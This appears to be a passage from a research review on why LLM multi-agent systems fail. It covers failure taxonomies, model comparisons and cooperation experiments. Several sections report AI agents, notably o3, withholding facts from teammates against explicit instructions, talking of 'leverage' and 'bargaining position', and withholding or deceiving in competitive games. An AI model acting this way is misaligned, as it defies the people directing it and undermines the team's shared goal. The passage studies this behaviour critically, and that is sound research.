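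Replay has a similar problem with the 70 of the 200 tasks that change a website. If an agent created a record before the chosen step, SymTrace supplies the old confirmation message but doesn't create the record again, so the agent may later look for a record that no longer exists.

Replay would also have been of limited use for testing ChatDev's role rewrite, which changes the prompts from the first message and so leaves no earlier history to hold fixed. Testing that repair requires many full runs of both versions. Replay would suit the looping repair better. A researcher could replay each run to the point where the original ChatDev stops, then compare delivering the program with letting the chief technology officer send it back.

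### Agreement on what went wrong

The study's labels come from MAST, which the researchers reduced to four broader categories. Three annotators chose a main category for each of the 536 failures and also marked every category that applied. They marked exactly the same set of categories in 52% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57.

Kappa was about 0.7 for three of the categories but only 0.37 for repeated or stalled progress. This category combines two of MAST's three most common modes, step repetition and missing a stopping point. The researchers' rule allows one justified retry, or another attempt with new information, and counts repetition as a failure only once it is clear from the trace that the plan cannot work. Annotators can easily disagree about when that became clear.

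A fourth annotator reviewed the three sets of labels and made the final decision, adding 123 labels that none of the others had given, 86 of them for repeated or stalled progress, and removing 16 that all three had given. The reference labels therefore depend in places on one person's judgement, which makes the repair rates for each category and the figures for how often the same failure recurred less certain. The overall repair rate of 20.15% does not depend on these labels, because the software's own rules determined where to intervene and the benchmarks' evaluators determined which runs had succeeded.

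## Which failures change when the model changes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* conjectures that better base models alone will not remove all the failures in MAST. The repairs to ChatDev and MathChat could not test this conjecture because they kept the model fixed.

As worded, the conjecture is modest, since it would be true even if better models removed thirteen of the fourteen failure modes. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) turn it into a stronger claim in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, where they write that 79% of the failures MAST recorded come from specification and coordination rather than from limits of the base model. That figure matches the sum of MAST's first two categories in the early count (41.8% and 36.9%), so they treat the names of the categories as causes. When the Berkeley team built the list, it also concentrated on failures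 that better design could reduce, so the list will contain many failures that look like design faults, whatever their share of all failures.

### CodeLlama and Qwen in the same two frameworks

In MAST's data, the best test of the conjecture uses two open-weight models, CodeLlama-7B from 2023 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 2024. The team ran each model in both ChatDev and MetaGPT on 100 programming tasks, producing 400 traces. Each combination has 100 traces, so the counts below are also percentages of runs.

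| Failure mode | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobey task specification | 76 | 35 | 94 | 12 |
| Disobey role specification | 45 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Step repetition | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Loss of conversation history | 46 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Task derailment | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 93 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
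| Premature termination | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |
| No or incomplete verification | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |
| Incorrect verification | 69 | 12 | 56 | 32 |
| All fourteen modes | 801 | 293 | 580 | 213 |

The judge assigned 63% fewer labels in total with Qwen than with CodeLlama in both frameworks. ChatDev's agents broke out of their roles in 45 runs with CodeLlama and 4 with Qwen. Design alone can't explain that difference, because the prompts, roles and message routes were the same for both models. Most of what the judge recorded for CodeLlama looks like a capability limit.

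Two of ChatDev's failures hardly changed. Step repetition went from 97 runs to 96, and missed stopping points went from 97 to 94. MetaGPT's figures show that avoiding missed stopping points required both its design and a capable model, though ChatDev's figures alone might suggest a pure design fault. With the same Qwen model, MetaGPT missed its stopping point in 3 runs, compared with ChatDev's 94. With CodeLlama, MetaGPT missed it in 76 runs.

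An even stronger model might also have worked well with ChatDev's design. In the team's separate comparison of successful and failed runs, which used GPT-4o on 30 tasks, the judge marked step repetition in 6 ChatDev runs and a missed stopping point in 2. This evidence is weak because the tasks were different and the two sets of labels don't agree well on how ChatDev compares with MetaGPT. If it holds up, a failure can look like a design fault across one range of models but become less common with stronger ones.

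The flat counts may also hide some improvement. A run that repeats one step counts the same as a run that repeats fifty, so Qwen could have repeated far fewer steps per run than CodeLlama and still received 96 labels.

Premature termination in MetaGPT became more common when Qwen replaced CodeLlama, rising from 26 runs to 47. The 95% interval for the increase is about 8 to 34 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Missed stopping points fell from 76 to 3, and fixing that failure may have exposed premature termination. Perhaps CodeLlama's agents rarely recognised a point where they could plausibly stop, whereas Qwen's agents reached such a point but often stopped too soon.

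The verification labels suggest that ChatDev's separate stages for reviewing and testing code may help only when the model is able to use them. They did not seem to help with CodeLlama, where checks were missing or incomplete in 67 ChatDev runs and 55 MetaGPT runs. With Qwen, the figures were 16 and 51. The Berkeley team found a similar contrast with GPT-4o, where MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failure labels than ChatDev in the first two categories but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

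The comparison uses two old models and machine-assigned labels, and the models differ in size, training and maker as well as in general ability. The team did not have people check whether the 400 programs worked, so nobody knows how many more Qwen got right.

### Why shares and rates can move in opposite directions

MAST's results often appear as shares of all labels, which are a poor guide to whether a failure is becoming less common. Suppose an old model skips verification in 40 of 100 runs, and the judge assigns 360 other labels to those runs. Skipped verification then makes up 10% of the 400 labels. If a new model skips verification in 30 of 100 runs and receives only 70 other labels, skipped verification falls from 40% to 30% of runs but rises from 10% to 30% of labels.

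In MetaGPT, incorrect verification fell from 56 runs with CodeLlama to 32 with Qwen, but its share of labels rose from 9.7% to 15.0%. The three verification modes together fell slightly, from 137 labels to 130, but their share rose from 24% to 61% because other failures fell much more. A chart of Qwen's failures would show verification as the dominant problem, and a reader could easily mistake it for a new one.

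A failure can also become much rarer while its share of all failures stays the same, as happens when the total falls by two-thirds. To learn whether a failure has become rarer, one has to count the runs in which it occurs and keep the tasks the same.

### GPT-4o, Claude and harder tasks

The Berkeley team also compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MetaGPT. GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures and also had fewer failures between agents. Both models had many verification failures, and GPT-4o had only slightly fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newer model, so a later release did not guarantee fewer failures. MetaGPT's prompts may have suited GPT-4o better. The judge, o1, came from the same company as GPT-4o and might have been better at following that model's traces.

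Another comparison kept the AG2 framework and changed the benchmark. The judge assigned about 2.2 failure labels per run on school mathematics, 2.7 on MMLU (a general knowledge test), and 3.1 on olympiad problems. Harder problems seem to produce more failures in the same design, as expected if capability limits cause them, but longer attempts also give a design fault more chances to appear.

The details are less reliable. The team writes that failures between agents are much rarer on school mathematics, but the accompanying figures show the highest rate there, 1.33 per run. The team also gives GPT-4o as the model throughout, but the description of the dataset lists other models for two of the three benchmarks. Some of the difference between benchmarks may therefore come from the model rather than the difficulty of the problems.

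If task difficulty matters, failure rates in practical use may not fall as models improve, because people tend to give better models harder work. A company could switch to a better model, assign it longer projects and see as many failures as before, even if the new model failed less often on the old tasks.

### One agent with three newer models

Sebin and colleagues kept the software fixed and changed the model in their 310 runs on ITBench, a benchmark in which an agent diagnoses faults in online services. The agent works alone, so the results cannot show whether communication between agents improves, but they do cover the many MAST modes that a single agent can exhibit. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports how often incorrect verification occurred in failed and successful runs with the same three models. In the table, recall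 is the share of a fault's true causes that the agent named.

| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs with lost conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Incorrect verification, failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification, successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |

Gemini-3-Flash, the model with the best recall, had about half as many failure modes per failed run as the model with the worst. This understates the difference, because its average leaves out the runs in which it succeeded and the others failed. Loss of conversation history disappeared. Incorrect verification became less common but still occurred in two-thirds of Gemini-3-Flash's failures. Some of that is unavoidable, since an agent that confidently submits a wrong diagnosis has nearly always checked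 it badly.

Counting labels can overstate the number of separate problems. Cemri, Pan and Stoica describe GPT-OSS-120B's failures as a "cascading collapse", in which one small reasoning error sets off several more. Suppose an agent misreads a log and, as a result, drifts off the task, repeats its searches and approves the wrong answer. A model that reads the log correctly would avoid all four labels. Such cascades may partly explain the 63% fall between CodeLlama and Qwen.

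Jha and colleagues also count 86 cases of step repetition with GPT-OSS-120B and 36 with Gemini-3-Flash, but these counts can't be read as percentages. They report that Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed runs, which would mean at least 59 cases in 100 runs, so the counts must come from a different set of runs.

They also list how common each MAST failure mode was in their own runs, but the percentages are the ones MAST published. One of the listed modes is withholding information from other agents, although their system had only one agent. They then argue that a new architecture, in which ordinary software decides what to investigate next and when to stop, eliminates the design and verification categories and therefore over two-thirds of observed failures. The new architecture did diagnose faults more consistently than the old one. But MAST's percentages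 are shares of failure labels from other systems, such as ChatDev and AG2, so they cannot show how many of this agent's failures the new architecture removed.

Such work remained hard for models stronger than these three. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, later ran a test based on ITBench, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score of 47%. That score is not comparable with the recall figures above, and it has no accompanying MAST labels.

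### Splitting one problem between two agents

To find out whether coordination itself improves with the model, a researcher needs tasks that a model can do alone but has more trouble doing with a partner. *The Collaboration Tax* (August 2026) describes an experiment of this kind with eleven models and 32 puzzles. In one, each of two agents sees about half of a maze, and they have to agree on a route by exchanging messages. Neither half is enough to find the answer. The "tax" is the score of one agent with the whole puzzle minus the score of two copies of the same model with half each:

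tax = solo score − pair score

Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and each average covers 50 attempts. A language model extracts the final answer from the conversation and a program scores it, so the tax does not depend on how anyone labels the failures.

The researchers also gave a single agent both halves in the form the pair would have seen. This separates the difficulty of combining two partial views from the difficulty of working with another agent.

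| Puzzle type | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as schedules | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A single agent lost at most 0.05 when it had to combine the halves. Dividing the halves between two agents added a loss of 0.10 to 0.27, which was 80–86% of the total. These pairs were teams in Radner's sense, because no agent had a payoff of its own, and they lost a good deal even though the task had no built-in conflict of interest.

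In one failed pair, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the second agent drew a combined map, proposed a route and ended the conversation in the same message. Its map showed a wall on a square that the route crossed, but when it checked the route a few lines later, it described that square as open. The first agent might have caught the contradiction, but it had no chance to reply because the rules let either agent end the conversation at any time. ChatDev's product officer had caused a similar problem by ending discussions too early.

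Working in pairs lowered scores much less for strong models than for weak ones. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score. GPT-5 fell 6%, from 0.994 alone to 0.932 with a copy of itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell 8%, from 0.945 to 0.869. (An appendix describes the two pair scores as solo scores, but the main text describes them as pair scores, and they don't match the solo results reported elsewhere.) On constraint puzzles, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than one, as did two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

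The researchers say the tax falls as capability rises, with no exceptions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their chart ranks the models by the size of the tax and not by a separate measure of ability. GPT-4o-mini also scored only 0.575 alone, so its pairs faced puzzles that it often couldn't solve by itself. Still, the contrast between GPT-5 and the small models is too large to dismiss.

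Whether a conversation finished also depended mostly on which model took part, at least in this protocol. The software cut off any conversation that reached 50 exchanges, which happened in 14.1% of conversations between copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 9.7% of those between copies of GPT-4o-mini and none of those between copies of GPT-5. The prompts and stopping rules were identical, and no judge was involved.

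The GPT-5 result also shows how the Berkeley team's expectation can be compatible with rapid improvement. Averaged over all eleven models, pairs fell about 0.38 short of a perfect score, and the coordination tax accounted for 0.22 of that, or 57%. Pairs of GPT-5 fell only 0.068 short, but the tax accounted for 0.062 of that, or 91%. GPT-5's tax was less than a third of the average, yet it made up nearly all of the model's remaining losses.

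#### What a better prompt recovered

A language-model judge labelled each conversation for four kinds of good practice: basing claims on information that an agent had, asking the partner for missing facts, combining both views before deciding, and recalculating the answer before accepting it. On 100 conversations, its kappa with the majority of four experts was 0.71, 0.67, 0.73 and 0.51 respectively. Failed conversations lacked these practices more often than successful ones did, and 67% of the failed ones lacked at least two.

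The researchers then added instructions for all four practices to the prompt, which removed 38% (± 14 points) of the tax. They conclude that the failures are behaviours rather than capability limits, because a prompt could not have removed a limit on reasoning.

The single-agent control supports part of this conclusion, since the models could combine two views well enough alone. But finding out what a partner knows is also an ability, and the small models seem to have had less of it. Spelling out each step also makes the task easier for a weak model. More than half of the tax remained, and that could be due to the models or to the prompt.

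The prompt may also help stronger models less. Pairs in this part of the study averaged about 0.40 without the new instructions, compared with about 0.62 across all eleven models, so this part probably used weaker models. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper reports an average improvement of 0.079 in one place and 0.037 in another.

Replacing one of two GPT-4.1-nano agents with GPT-5 brought 61–70% of the gain from replacing both. Pairs of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.352, pairs of GPT-5 scored 0.932, and mixed pairs scored 0.706 or 0.756, depending on which model spoke first. The researchers tested only three combinations of a strong and a weak model, all with GPT-4.1-nano as the weak one.

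### Whether a team still beats one agent

A team of agents can fail less often with each new model and still become a worse choice than a single agent. Suppose an old model solves 30 of 100 tasks alone and 45 as a team, while a new model solves 90 alone and 85 as a team. The team's failures drop from 55 to 15, but the new model does better alone.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined both questions on six benchmarks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, across 260 configurations of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, and kept tools, prompts and total computation the same. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and software combined their answers. In the second, a supervisor directed the agents, and in the third, they wrote to each other as equals. The fourth kind had a supervisor and also let the agents write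 to each other.

Average scores rose with the model's general ability in every design. A team's advantage over a single agent depended much more on the task than on the model's ability. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with a supervisor scored 80.8% higher than one agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than one agent. These are relative changes, so a fall of 70% would reduce a score of 20% to 6%.

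Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. This is partly because higher scores leave less room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead. A team can at most double a score of 50%, but it can raise a score of 90% by no more than a ninth. If the threshold held generally, teams would be worth using on fewer and fewer tasks as models improved.

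The threshold is only a tendency, though, because the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in performance on data it was not fitted to. Total computation was also fixed, so each agent in a team had less than an agent working alone. A team with more computation might have done better.

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared teams designed automatically by six programs with a single model that answered each question five times and took a majority vote. The teams were allowed to spend more than the single model. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5. On science questions, software repairs and web research, the teams usually did no better than the single model, and some cost ten times as much. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which teams of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did better.

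The same study provides a clear exception to the 45% threshold. The researchers created 588 problems in which a model must search tables of share prices and work out which investor could first have reached a given profit or loss. They also designed a team of agents by hand for this task. One agent interpreted the question, others found the prices and did the calculations for each investor, and ordinary software assigned the work and compared the results.

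| Model | Majority vote of five answers | Team designed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 96.5% |

GPT-4o did not benefit from the same team, because it kept making errors in finding prices and calculating. A well-designed system therefore helped the strongest model most, much as ChatDev's review stages seemed to help Qwen and not CodeLlama. This counts against the idea that good organisation mainly compensates for weak models. It also somewhat supports the Berkeley team's conjecture, because GPT-5 could solve nearly all the problems but still failed 43% of them without a suitable design.

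It is less clear that GPT-5 needed a team. Software did the final comparison and kept the investors' data apart. A single agent with the same software might have done as well, and the majority vote did not test that.

Using a better model was usually more effective than organising a weaker one into a team. A single GPT-5 with majority voting beat the most elaborate GPT-4o teams with less than half the tokens. In one of the automatic designs, GPT-5 agents all agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases, compared with about 70% for GPT-4o. Agents that already agree have little to coordinate, so such a team can avoid coordination failures without coordinating.

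It is hard to compare designs fairly, because a team often has more information than a single agent as well as a different structure. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same access to information throughout, and varied only how the agents worked together. On 100 forecasting questions, none of the differences between their five designs remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. A sample of that size could easily miss small effects of design.

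Correct answers do not prove that a team worked together, either. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested teams that software had developed for one subject, such as law, on questions from another, such as science. A language model labelled 100 of their traces with MAST. It attributed 59% of failures to six modes concerning roles and connections, including agents that ignored their roles or each other's messages. In some of these runs, the final answer was still right because one agent had solved the problem alone.

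The researchers also gave teams roles or connections developed for other subjects. Replacing the roles lowered accuracy by 9 to 19 percentage points, while replacing the connections changed it by between −5 and +3 points. The instructions each agent received seem to have mattered much more than the routes messages took between agents. A stronger model could raise such a team's score while its agents continued to ignore each other.

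## An experiment that separates withholding from inability

Agents that ignore each other may be unable to cooperate or unwilling to, and MAST's "information withholding" label covers both. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game that tests ability and willingness separately. Ten copies of one model play for twenty rounds. Each copy needs facts that the others hold, and an agent loses nothing by sharing them. Every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

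The game has 100 facts, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales, and each agent starts with ten that nobody else has. An agent always has two tasks, each requiring four facts drawn at random from the 100. It can submit a task only when it holds all four. A submitted task earns $10,000, and a new one takes its place. A public directory shows who holds which fact. The agents take turns in random order each round, and during its turn an agent can request, send and submit as much as it likes. An agent that sends a fact keeps its own copy. It can also send a false value, which halves the recipient's revenue from the task and costs the sender nothing.

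### Own payoff and group payoff

An agent's own payoff is the revenue from the tasks it submits. If r is the $10,000 for each task and x(i, t) is the number of tasks that agent i submits in round t, then

R(i) = r × [x(i, 1) + x(i, 2) + … + x(i, 20)]

The group payoff W is the sum of R(i) over all ten agents.

Suppose agent 3 sends a fact to agent 1. Agent 3 still has the fact, so it can submit the same tasks as before and R(3) doesn't change. If the fact completes one of agent 1's tasks, R(1) and W both rise by $10,000. An agent that cares only about its own payoff therefore has no reason either to send the fact or to withhold it, while an agent that follows its instructions should always send it. Yadav and colleagues call this the instruction-utility gap.

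Sharing is neutral in this sense only if it doesn't change how the other agents behave. Twenty rounds are enough for agent 3 to gain by helping, if agent 1 returns favours, or perhaps by holding out, if agent 1 would trade something for the fact.

To find the most that a group could achieve, consider agents that cooperate perfectly. Each requests its missing facts in one round and submits its tasks in the next. Because an agent gives all its actions for a turn in a single reply, it can't request facts for its new tasks until the round after that. Two tasks therefore take two rounds, and the group completes about

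10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles = 200 tasks.

Scripted agents that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly above 200 because facts spread as the game goes on. By the last rounds, a fully cooperative agent would hold about 60 of the 100 facts, so about one new task in eight would need nothing from other agents.

### Automating one side of the exchange

Yadav and colleagues ran two further versions of the game. In the first, which they treat as a test of cooperation, software requests every missing fact from every agent listed as holding it, so no group can fail because its agents didn't ask. In the second, the test of competence, software answers every request truthfully, so agents can't withhold anything and only have to ask for the right facts and submit their tasks. The table gives average results over five games as percentages of the 204-task ceiling.

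| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

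OpenAI's o3 reached only 16.9% without automation but 94.9% when software answered the requests, so it could ask for the right facts and submit its tasks. Automating its requests instead didn't help. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3's agents were withholding or delaying facts they could have sent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the ceiling when software made the requests, which means its agents shared almost everything. It fell slightly further below the ceiling when its agents had to make the requests themselves.

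GPT-4.1-mini did badly in every version, as expected if the problem is a capability limit. Guaranteeing that requests were answered raised its score only to 14.4%, because an agent still had to request all the facts it lacked. Automating the requests helped more, but its agents then submitted only 55% of the tasks for which they had all four facts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most useful contrast with o3. Both did poorly without automation, and an annotator reading either model's traces would have found agents that lacked facts other agents held. But automating the requests nearly tripled Flash's score and didn't help o3, while automating the replies raised o3's score but not Flash's.

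### Why perfect requests made two models worse

The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. Without automation, its agents answered 94.6% of requests and the group's score reached half the ceiling. When software made the requests instead, the score fell by two-thirds. GPT-5-mini's score also fell, by half. If automation had only removed one way to fail, neither score should have dropped.

The response rate is the number of truthful replies as a percentage of requests. It can exceed 100% because agents sometimes send facts that nobody requested. The submission rate is the percentage of tasks submitted, counting only those for which an agent held all four facts.

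| Model | Response rate, no automation | Response rate, requests automated | Submission rate, no automation | Submission rate, requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94.6% | 76.5% | 95.4% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 65.0% | 95.1% | 70.5% |
| o3 | 60.1% | 61.7% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108.1% | 95.9% | 99.8% | 96.2% |

GPT-5-mini's agents answered a larger share of requests when software sent the requests, but the group completed half as many tasks. The score with automated requests therefore reflects more than willingness to share, because agents still had to submit their own tasks and often failed to. In this version, o3's groups submitted an average of 31 tasks, or 42.6% of those they could have submitted. Withholding can't explain the roughly 42 tasks they left unsubmitted, because they had already gathered the facts for them.

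It isn't clear why agents didn't submit these tasks, since o3 submitted every such task when software answered its requests. Agents may have overlooked facts they hadn't requested themselves, or the automated requests may have distracted them from their own tasks. o3-mini's groups exchanged roughly 800 messages per game with automated requests and 450 without. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed well under the same conditions, so if the messages were a distraction, some models handled them much better than others.

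The response rates are also uncertain. An appendix on games of different lengths gives o3-mini's response rate in the ordinary twenty-round game as 70.5% instead of 94.6%, and GPT-4.1-mini's as 15.8% instead of 77.0%, although the numbers of completed tasks are the same. Yadav and colleagues apparently counted replies in two ways. If the lower figure for o3-mini is more accurate, its agents were already withholding a lot before any automation, but that wouldn't explain why they then did so much worse.

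Yadav and colleagues argue that technical limitations cannot explain the low scores with automated requests, but they don't discuss why two of those scores were lower than without automation. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that o3's agents were unwilling to answer some requests. They answered about three-fifths of requests when they lost nothing by answering, while the agents of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered more than nine-tenths. The evidence that o3-mini's agents were unwilling is much weaker.

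### Does capability predict cooperation?

Yadav and colleagues tested whether more capable models cooperate better by comparing each model's output in the ordinary game with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The correlation was r = 0.16 (p = 0.71). With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

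Output also combines asking, sharing and submitting. The paper's most striking contrast is in output, where o3 reached 16.9% and the smaller o3-mini 50.4%. But on the paper's own test of cooperation they scored 15.2% and 17.2%, which is no real difference. The stronger of the two Google models cooperated more. The experiment shows that a capable model can cooperate badly, but gives little reason to think that capability makes cooperation worse.

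o3's low score does at least hold up in other versions of the game. It reached 15% of the ceiling in ten rounds, 25% in thirty, and 18% when the group had twenty agents. DeepSeek-R1 was less stable. Doubling its group from ten agents to twenty didn't increase the number of tasks completed at all, so its share of the ceiling fell from over 40% to 20%.

### What the agents wrote

Each agent returned a short text called its private thoughts along with its actions. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these texts for phrases about withholding facts, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's and at most 0.3% of any other model's. o3 also used market terms such as "trade" and "bargaining position" 27 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that the models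 that cooperated poorly withheld facts as a deliberate strategy.

This conclusion doesn't extend to o3-mini, which they also class as uncooperative, because only 0.1% of its thoughts contained such phrases. The o3-mini games in this analysis also averaged 27 completed tasks, against 103 in the main results, so they probably came from different runs or conditions. The search was crude, since it counted the word "leverage" in any sense, including an agent's plan to leverage the directory.

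Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may rationalise a choice instead of causing it. They reply that the patterns were consistent across games, so they probably reflect something real about the decisions. But a model could produce the same rationalisation every time. In the response format they published, the model writes down its actions before it explains them. (o3 also reasons before it replies, but that reasoning is a separate text.) o3's behaviour in the decomposition is stronger evidence, because it agrees with what o3 wrote.

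Some of o3's thoughts suggest confusion as much as strategy. One reads, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." But a sender always keeps its copy, so the agent would have lost nothing by sending first. The published prompt describes sending as a "transfer" and doesn't mention that the sender keeps the fact. An attentive agent could have worked this out, because facts it had sent stayed on its list. If o3 missed this, sharing a fact would have seemed to mean losing it. Another o3 agent described a fact with the value 100 as a great bargaining chip, although the size of the number had no effect on revenue.

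The prompt may also have encouraged competition. It placed the agents in a company and showed them a "revenue board" with everyone's earnings in dollars, although Yadav and colleagues write that the trading language emerged without any financial framing. Each agent also saw earlier messages and its own past thoughts, so one agent's offer to trade could have led the others to use similar language for the rest of the game. In the paper's sample of an agent's context, several agents are already asking what they can get in exchange.

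*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, from the same conference as Yadav and colleagues' paper (ICML 2026), reports that agents with competitive goals withdrew from communication and hoarded resources. In 61–93% of the rounds in which agents planned a deception, they withheld something instead of sending a deceptive message. But those agents had rivalry written into their goals, whereas a revenue board is at most a hint of it.

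### A protocol, a bonus and hidden revenues

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was an explicit protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send facts to those who asked, and submit tasks as soon as they could. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each fact shared, and the third hid the revenue board. The table gives the average number of tasks completed.

| Model | No remedy | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden revenues |
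|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

According to Yadav and colleagues, the protocol helps models that lack competence and the bonus helps models that lack willingness. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this pattern. It scored 95.3% on the competence test, yet the protocol doubled its output and helped it more than the bonus did. This is less surprising given that the protocol also told agents to send facts. Seven of the eight models did better with the protocol than with the bonus. For GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which gained the most from the protocol,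 much of the original problem may have been a design fault, since the prompt gave the agents a goal and left them to work out what it required.

The exception is o3, whose output nearly tripled with the bonus. This is some evidence of an agency problem, because incentives shouldn't help a model that can't do the task. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, completed 14.2 tasks instead of 11.8, a change well within the margin of error.

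But o3 didn't respond quite as a self-interested agent would. An agent that understood the bonus and cared only about its own revenue would have answered every request, but o3's response rate rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%. Its submission rate rose much more, from 44.6% to 77.4%, although the bonus paid nothing for submitting. About half of the improvement came from the higher submission rate, and the rest came from agents having the facts for more tasks. Announcing the bonus may have worked partly as a hint about how to play. It can't have been only a hint, or at least not the same hint the protocol gave, because the protocol spelled out all three steps and helped o3 less.

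The bonus is also more expensive than it sounds. Yadav and colleagues call it tiny, at 10% of a task's value, but an agent may need up to four facts for one task. If each of o3's 100 tasks required three or four shared facts, the bonuses would cost $300,000 to $400,000. That would leave $600,000 to $700,000 of the revenue, compared with about $628,000 under the protocol, which cost nothing.

Hiding the revenue board was meant to test whether comparison with others made agents competitive. The same change removed public system messages and each agent's memory of its own thoughts, so any gain could have come from a shorter and simpler context. o3, which wrote about bargaining far more than any other model, improved only from 34.4 to 42.0 tasks, with a margin of error of 12.6. This is some evidence against the revenue board having caused o3's behaviour. However, the prompt still described the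 goal as revenue, so agents could still have seen the task as competitive without the board.

### Evidence from newer models

All eight models date from 2025, and there seems to be no direct replication with newer ones. The nearest equivalent is Malenfant's game. When helping another agent left the helper neither better nor worse off, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 usually helped, but Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra helped in only 11 of 405 cases. When helping brought Nemotron a small gain, it helped in 404 of 405. So at least one 2026 model still withholds help when it has nothing to gain, and a small incentive can change that. The comparison is imperfect because helpers in Malenfant's game gave something up and the reward then made up for it, whereas helpers in Yadav and colleagues' game gave up nothing.

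Models also differ in whether they leave useful information where others can find it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could save intermediate results in a store that the researchers said was for the agent's own convenience. Nobody told the agents that a partner could read it. Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved an intermediate result in 100 trials, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-nano always did. Across the nine models tested, how often a model saved results didn't follow the makers' own ranking of their models. A partner of Gemini 3.7 Flash would have gone without these results, but Gemini can't have been withholding them from an agent it didn't know about.

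Teams lose information even when no member has a payoff of its own. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models decisions based on contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. Success was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread across a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when team members had to find their facts in the original documents. The team shared a single payoff, so private rewards can't explain these losses. Training agents on the quality of the final decision improved how they chose speakers and communicated, although the reward didn't depend on communication.

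*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) uses small open-weight models to look more closely at how information goes missing. In one task, an agent knew an error code and its partner had the manual for looking it up. Gemma-4-E4B failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, though it had no reason to keep it secret. In another test, Qwen3.5-27B received a complete table with 1,024 entries and gave 3 wrong answers out of 25. It got all 25 right when the researchers allowed it more reasoning. An annotator who saw only the wrong decision might suspect withholding in both cases, but in the second the model had received all the information.

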